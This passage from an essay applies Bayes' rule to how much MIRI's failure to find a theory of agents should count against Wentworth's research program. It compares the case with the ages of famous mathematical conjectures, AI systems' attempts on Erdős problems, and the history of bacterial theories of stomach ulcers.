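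Critics writing in 2025 had a different complaint. One compared agent foundations to string theory because both try to explain something real by reasoning about extreme cases, very high intelligence in agent foundations and very high energies in string theory. The critic doubted that the idealized models were relevant, because nobody had connected them to real systems. One researcher offered a connection involving Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and favors the short ones. The researcher had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at the same task without special training, and reported that they apparently were, but conceded that the connection was very loose.

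Another critic went further and claimed that research whose authors struggle even to imagine a relevant experiment has always failed. The critic added that its basic models predate deep learning, and cited Wentworth's failed image editor. Alex Altair, whose remark about experiments had prompted the criticism, replied that the critic had exaggerated what he said. He said that after a little over three years he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and that he would test one when he did.

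Altair never expected a bridge to real systems this early, so for him its absence has an $L$ near 1. Wentworth expected one by mid-2022, so the criticism is much stronger against him. But he has tried to connect his work to real systems more than these critics suggest. In one early test, he searched for a simple statistical model inside equations that describe how *E. coli* moves toward food. He found that the data did not uniquely determine the model, which was useful to know but did not provide the bridge he expected.

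#### Evidence, prior and relevance

Some of these disputes are about $L$. How informative the record is depends on how many people worked at MIRI, whether they aimed at Wentworth's target, whether their approach could have worked, and how much weight their leaders' judgment deserves. Studying MIRI more closely could narrow these disagreements.

Other arguments are about the prior. In a later discussion, one participant thought intelligence too complicated for theories like those of physics. Another replied that people might have said the same about motion before Newton, though he admitted that some fields do stay messy. A third said that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find such a theory, compared with the effort spent on deep learning. This last point explains why MIRI's failure is weak evidence, but it gives a pessimist no reason to become an optimist. With the central $L$ of 0.88,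 someone who starts at 80% ends at 77.9% and someone who starts at 20% ends at 18.0%, so they remain about 60 points apart even if they agree completely about MIRI.

The claim that theory without experiments always fails is also mostly a prior, since it rests on the history of other fields. Some people doubt that a solution would help even if somebody found one. A mathematician who came up with the main idea behind MIRI's cooperation result thinks that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems that companies are building, and considers it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Whether a solution would help matters a great deal to a funder, but MIRI's failure to find a theory is not evidence either way.

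### Why the update may feel larger than it is

Most people who react to MIRI's record do not calculate anything. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) model people as knowing which direction new information should move them but being unsure how far, so they tend to move too far when the information is weak and not far enough when it is strong. Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction to weak signals in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. People in those markets have money at stake, so the error is not just due to participants in experiments not trying.

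To see what this could do here, suppose that an observer's intuitive $L$ is the geometric mean of the correct one and a "typical" 0.5. (Both the rule and the 0.5 are invented for illustration.)

| | Correct $L$ | Correct chance | Intuitive $L$ | Intuitive chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.88 | 46.8% | 0.66 | 39.9% |
| High case | 0.11 | 9.6% | 0.23 | 18.7% |

In the central case, the probability the observer assigns falls by ten percentage points when it should fall by three. In the high case, it falls too little. The experiments therefore give people who had modest expectations of MIRI a reason to suspect that they overreacted, and people who expected quick success a reason to suspect that they underreacted.

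Other research mostly supports this. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) finds that people in inference experiments usually react too little, but that overreaction becomes more common as signals get weaker. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models people who pay attention to whatever stands out and process information imprecisely, and predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. Agent foundations fits that description well, and the news that MIRI gave up stands out far more than the size of its staff.

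I would not rely on this too heavily. Bayes' rule gives a correct answer in an abstract experiment, but nobody has a correct answer for MIRI's record. Models of limited attention do not always predict overreaction to weak signals when people neglect several features of the evidence at once, and an observer here could easily neglect effort, quality and overlap together. People who work in the field also have personal reasons to underreact. A simple check is to ask how likely MIRI was to have produced what Wentworth needs by 2021, if it was there to find. Someone who answers "maybe one chance in eight" has an $L$ of about 0.88, and has reason to be suspicious if their confidence in his program fell by much more than three points.

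## How similar inferences have turned out

Nobody knows yet whether a theory of agents can be found, so MIRI's case can't show whether any of these updates would have been right. In mathematics and medicine, there are problems that people failed to solve for decades and whose outcomes are now known.

### Famous conjectures

A mathematical conjecture is a precise claim that nobody has proved or refuted. It has a starting date, and people usually agree on when it was settled. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which had changed status. The group estimated the fraction still open at each age, using a standard method that accounts for unresolved conjectures. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely.

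That curve is the constant-rate model, in which an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year and a 5.8% chance in any given decade, however old it is. Under a log-uniform prior on the time to resolution, the chance declines with age if the same number of people work on the conjecture every year. With a range of 1 to 1,000 years, a conjecture that has been open for ten years has a 15% chance of being resolved in the next ten, and one that has been open for a hundred years has a 4% chance.

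The data are weaker evidence against the log-uniform prior than they look, because they track years, while the prior is over total effort. If the total work on a conjecture grows by 3% a year (a guess), a Pareto distribution also predicts a constant chance per year. Matching the observed 0.6% would require an exponent $a$ of 0.2, about what the running example implied.

The sample could also hide a decline in the rate at which conjectures are solved. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are. Especially hard conjectures may also be more notable. In that case the sample leaves out many easy ones that were solved quickly, and it understates the early rate. The rate should fall in any mixture of easy and hard problems because the easy ones are solved first, so a constant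 rate is a little suspicious.

A conjecture famous enough to be on the list had a 94% chance of going a decade without a solution. If an average of four people had worked on each one full time, a half chance of solving it would take 468 researcher-years, close to the hard case of 500. Someone who thought agent foundations was comparable to a famous conjecture should therefore have gone from 50% to 48.5% after MIRI's decade. But almost every conjecture can be proved or refuted, so its age is mostly evidence of how hard it is, whereas a theory of agents might not exist at all.

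### What "open" means for an Erdős problem

The number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of the effort spent on it when nobody knows how many people tried to solve it. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that catalogs them. AI systems have since attempted the open ones in bulk.

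Over a week in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and human mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the correct ones relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Of the other 13, nine were for problems that already had solutions in the literature, and four seemed to be new. The experts thought none of the four amounted to a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises, given what was already published.

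Feng and colleagues say the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. A paper from 1981 had answered one of them in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing. The label "open" was also weak evidence that a problem was unsolved, since in practice it meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had already located published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved. They also mention mathematicians who wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

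Their conclusion about obscurity applies to only 13 problems, though. A system that solves 13 out of 700 will mostly solve the easiest, and the other 687 may be neglected, hard or both. The Erdős list is also not unusual in having neglected problems. *OEIS Open* (2026), a similar test on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, estimates that most of the conjectures have received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

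#### A harder list

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test designed to leave out obscure problems. Of the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal, and most had received much attention over the past few decades. Each of five AI models got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

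The research institute that ran the test then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the total rose to five, at a cost of over $220,000. The later count, from the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), includes solutions by anyone, many of them from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs.

| Who tried | Problems | Solved | Share |
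|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini agent, December 2025 | 700 | 13 (4 seemingly new) | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the extra attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| Anyone, by October 29, 2026 | 68 | 17 | 25% |

The shares don't show that neglected problems are easier, because the systems and budgets differed and only the second test required formal proofs. Solutions to problems on the full list were often known results or short arguments that the right expert could have supplied, whereas several solutions on Bloom's list settled questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

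So a lack of progress on two equally old problems can be very different evidence about whether they are tractable. Suppose both have been open for fifty years and $M$ is 50 for each, but one has had half a researcher-year of work and the other a hundred. For the neglected problem, $L$ is 0.99, and the chance that it is tractable stays at almost 50%. For the other, $L$ is 0.25, and the chance falls from 50% to 20%. MIRI's record lies between the two. People who say that agent foundations has been stuck "for over a decade" are citing its age, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many researcher-years of work it has had.

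The neglected problems also show that a problem can look unsolved because nobody has recognized the solution. Someone in control theory or learning theory may well have solved one of MIRI's subproblems under another name, though a complete theory of agents would hardly go unnoticed. Ruling this out would take a while, since Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature took longer than any other step.

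#### A likelihood ratio from real counts

Bloom's list makes it possible to calculate a likelihood ratio from actual outcomes. Count a problem as tractable if anyone had solved it by October 29. Astra's official run missed 15 of the 17 tractable problems and all 51 of the others, so

$$L = \frac{15/17}{51/51} = 0.88$$

An observer who somehow knew in advance that a quarter of the problems would fall should have lowered the chance for any particular one from 25% to 23% when Astra failed on it. The extra attempts left 12 of the 17 unsolved, for an $L$ of 0.71, and the chance drops to 19%. If more problems fall later, these ratios will probably move closer to 1. (That 0.88 is also the central figure for MIRI's record is a coincidence.)

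By early September, Astra had completed 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 remaining problems without solving any. Within about two months, people or other AI runs had solved 12 of the 63. Either a better approach or a bigger budget would explain why one system's failure predicted so little about the next attempt, but outsiders can't easily separate the two because OpenAI has not disclosed how it got its earlier results.

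The oldest of the five problems that Astra solved dates from 1931. It concerns how small the largest of $n$ whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) meet this condition, and the largest of them is half of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes. Like the physicists who searched for the ether, anyone who tried to prove the conjecture in those 95 years was bound to fail, and their failure was little evidence of whether somebody could settle the question.

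Overlap between problems is harder to judge. Bloom chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, but seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single insight might settle all seven, though Adamczewski and Bloom would be surprised if it did. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that after one recent breakthrough, related techniques solved other important problems within a few days. A program similar to MIRI's could benefit in the same way from a solution to someone else's problem, even if the two had seemed only loosely related.

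The Erdős results all concern questions that somebody had already stated. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test doesn't measure the ability to find good questions, which is the harder part in much of mathematics. The results are therefore a better guide to a well-defined subproblem, such as the tiling problem, than to Wentworth's whole plan.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Researchers can also abandon a correct hypothesis because a study fails to find evidence for it. Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria living there. According to Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Palmer's study was so widely read and convincing that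 researchers abandoned the bacterial hypothesis for decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of the disease. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Palmer had stained his samples with a dye that doesn't show this bacterium well, so his study is a simple case of an approach that could not work. If $v$ is the chance that the stain could reveal stomach bacteria, and a working stain was practically certain to find some among 1,180 people, then $L$ is about $1 - v$. A doctor who was 95% sure of the stain should have lowered their estimate from 50% to 5%. But Freedberg and Barron had already warned that this kind of stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited them. A doctor who took the warning seriously and gave the stain a 50% chance of working should have lowered their estimate only from 50% to 33%. Testing ten times as many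 patients would not have changed either result.

#### Zollman's model

Zollman used the case to motivate a model of how a community can give up on a method too early. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods whose success rates are unknown. They use the one that looks better so far, then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A method produces evidence only when someone uses it. If unlucky early results make the better method look worse and everyone hears about them, everyone drops that method, and no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake.

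Groups in which each scientist hears from only some of the others are less likely to make this mistake, because a few people keep using the unpopular method long enough to find out that it works. Strong initial convictions have the same effect. But groups with both features may never agree, so Zollman concludes that diversity should be temporary.

Groups that all rely on one misleading study quit together, much as approaches that share a flaw fail together. Limiting communication between groups can help prevent this, but *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested the model more widely and found that it helps only in a small range of cases where learning is especially difficult. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) adds that mechanisms that preserve diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works. Learning is probably especially difficult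 in agent foundations, since researchers get so little feedback, but nobody has fitted the model to that field.

In the model, $E$ stops growing once researchers leave a problem, so further years without a solution are not evidence. An observer in 1975 who counted twenty-one more years without anyone finding a bacterial cause would have been counting years in which hardly anyone looked. If money for agent foundations runs out, someone in 2040 could easily make the same mistake about MIRI by counting every year since 2013.

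#### Whether Palmer really stopped the research

The story may be wrong about Palmer, because the field had largely given up on bacteria before he published anything. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical literature on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his paper. Of the 162 papers they analyzed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and one of those discussed the idea in any detail.

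The search could have missed some work because it covered only one database and one language, and software rather than people had indexed many of the papers. Still, indexing errors would not easily explain a count as low as 4 out of 162. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case, the best-known example for Zollman's model, does not illustrate the harm he attributed to too much communication. The model may still describe other cases.

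They give several other reasons for the decline. Patients improved with treatments that reduced acid, including an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. Doctors increasingly blamed stress, particularly after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Several researchers saw bacteria in the stomach but thought they were there by accident or because of the ulcer.

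#### An abandonment that was right

Earlier research into bacterial causes of ulcers had also failed, and in this case the rejection was justified. Early in the twentieth century, Turck linked ulcers to one bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought reached the stomach through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and he recommended removing the infected tissue. Later researchers using his technique could not replicate his results. Removing every possible source of infection proved dangerous and practically impossible, and many people with such infections were healthy. By 1940 his theory had been flatly rejected.

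That was the right conclusion about Rosenow's theory, but it should have counted much less against the nearby claim that some other bacterium causes ulcers. Both programs assumed that bacteria are responsible, but they differed in the species, location and route of infection. Suppose that a doctor gave the general claim that some bacterium causes ulcers an even chance, and thought that if it was true, Turck and Rosenow each had a 20% chance of having found the culprit. After both had failed, $L$ for the general claim was 0.6, and the doctor should have lowered its probability from 50% to 37.5%.

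Far less than three-eighths of the literature of the 1940s was about bacteria. This was partly reasonable, because acid treatments worked and researchers can't pursue every hypothesis. But a hypothesis with a one in ten chance of explaining a common disease is worth a few people's time. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer have argued that the bacterial program deserved further work in the 1950s, even after Palmer, because doctors had the means to answer each of the main objections.

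Someone who dismisses Wentworth's program today because "MIRI tried that" is reasoning like a doctor in 1945 who ruled out all bacteria as a cause of ulcers because of Rosenow's work. The comparison shouldn't make anyone more optimistic about natural abstractions, though, because nobody has seen a general theory of agents, while doctors had seen bacteria in stomachs before anyone knew what they did.

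### Which cases people remember

Anyone defending a research program with discouraging results can cite ulcers, continental drift, Mendel's genetics or the ether case described earlier. These cases are famous because the neglected idea turned out to be right. People write less about the many ideas that were dropped and never revived.

Remembered cases can make abandoned programs look right far more often than they were. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 1,000 abandoned programs were right. If 15 of those 20 become famous when someone revives them, and 5 of the 980 wrong ones are remembered for some other reason, then three-quarters of the remembered programs were right, compared with 2% of all 1,000. Nobody has the real counts. Even Rosenow probably appears in histories of ulcer research mainly because a different bacterium was later found to cause ulcers.

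Radomski and colleagues think that prematurely abandoned hypotheses are quite rare. They say that when a community has reason to reject a theory that is in fact better, it usually splits, and somebody keeps working on the theory during the controversy. This gives some reason to trust a field's judgment. But if everyone abandons a correct idea and nobody ever revives it, historians will count it among the justified abandonments, so the known cases are only a minimum. The argument is also weaker for a field with a few dozen people, where a single funding decision can leave nobody working on the theory.

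Recent claims about AI and mathematics have a similar problem, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same system tried. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that "successes are announced and failures are not." *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős solutions of January 2026 as low-hanging fruit, as one would expect if people announce whichever problems are solved first. Feng and colleagues' list of 700 problems and Bloom's list of 68 avoid this bias because both were complete before the attempts began.

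Research programs seldom leave such a list. MIRI left a short one, the five open problems Soares named in 2015. He judged the progress on them himself, but he chose the problems before he knew the results.
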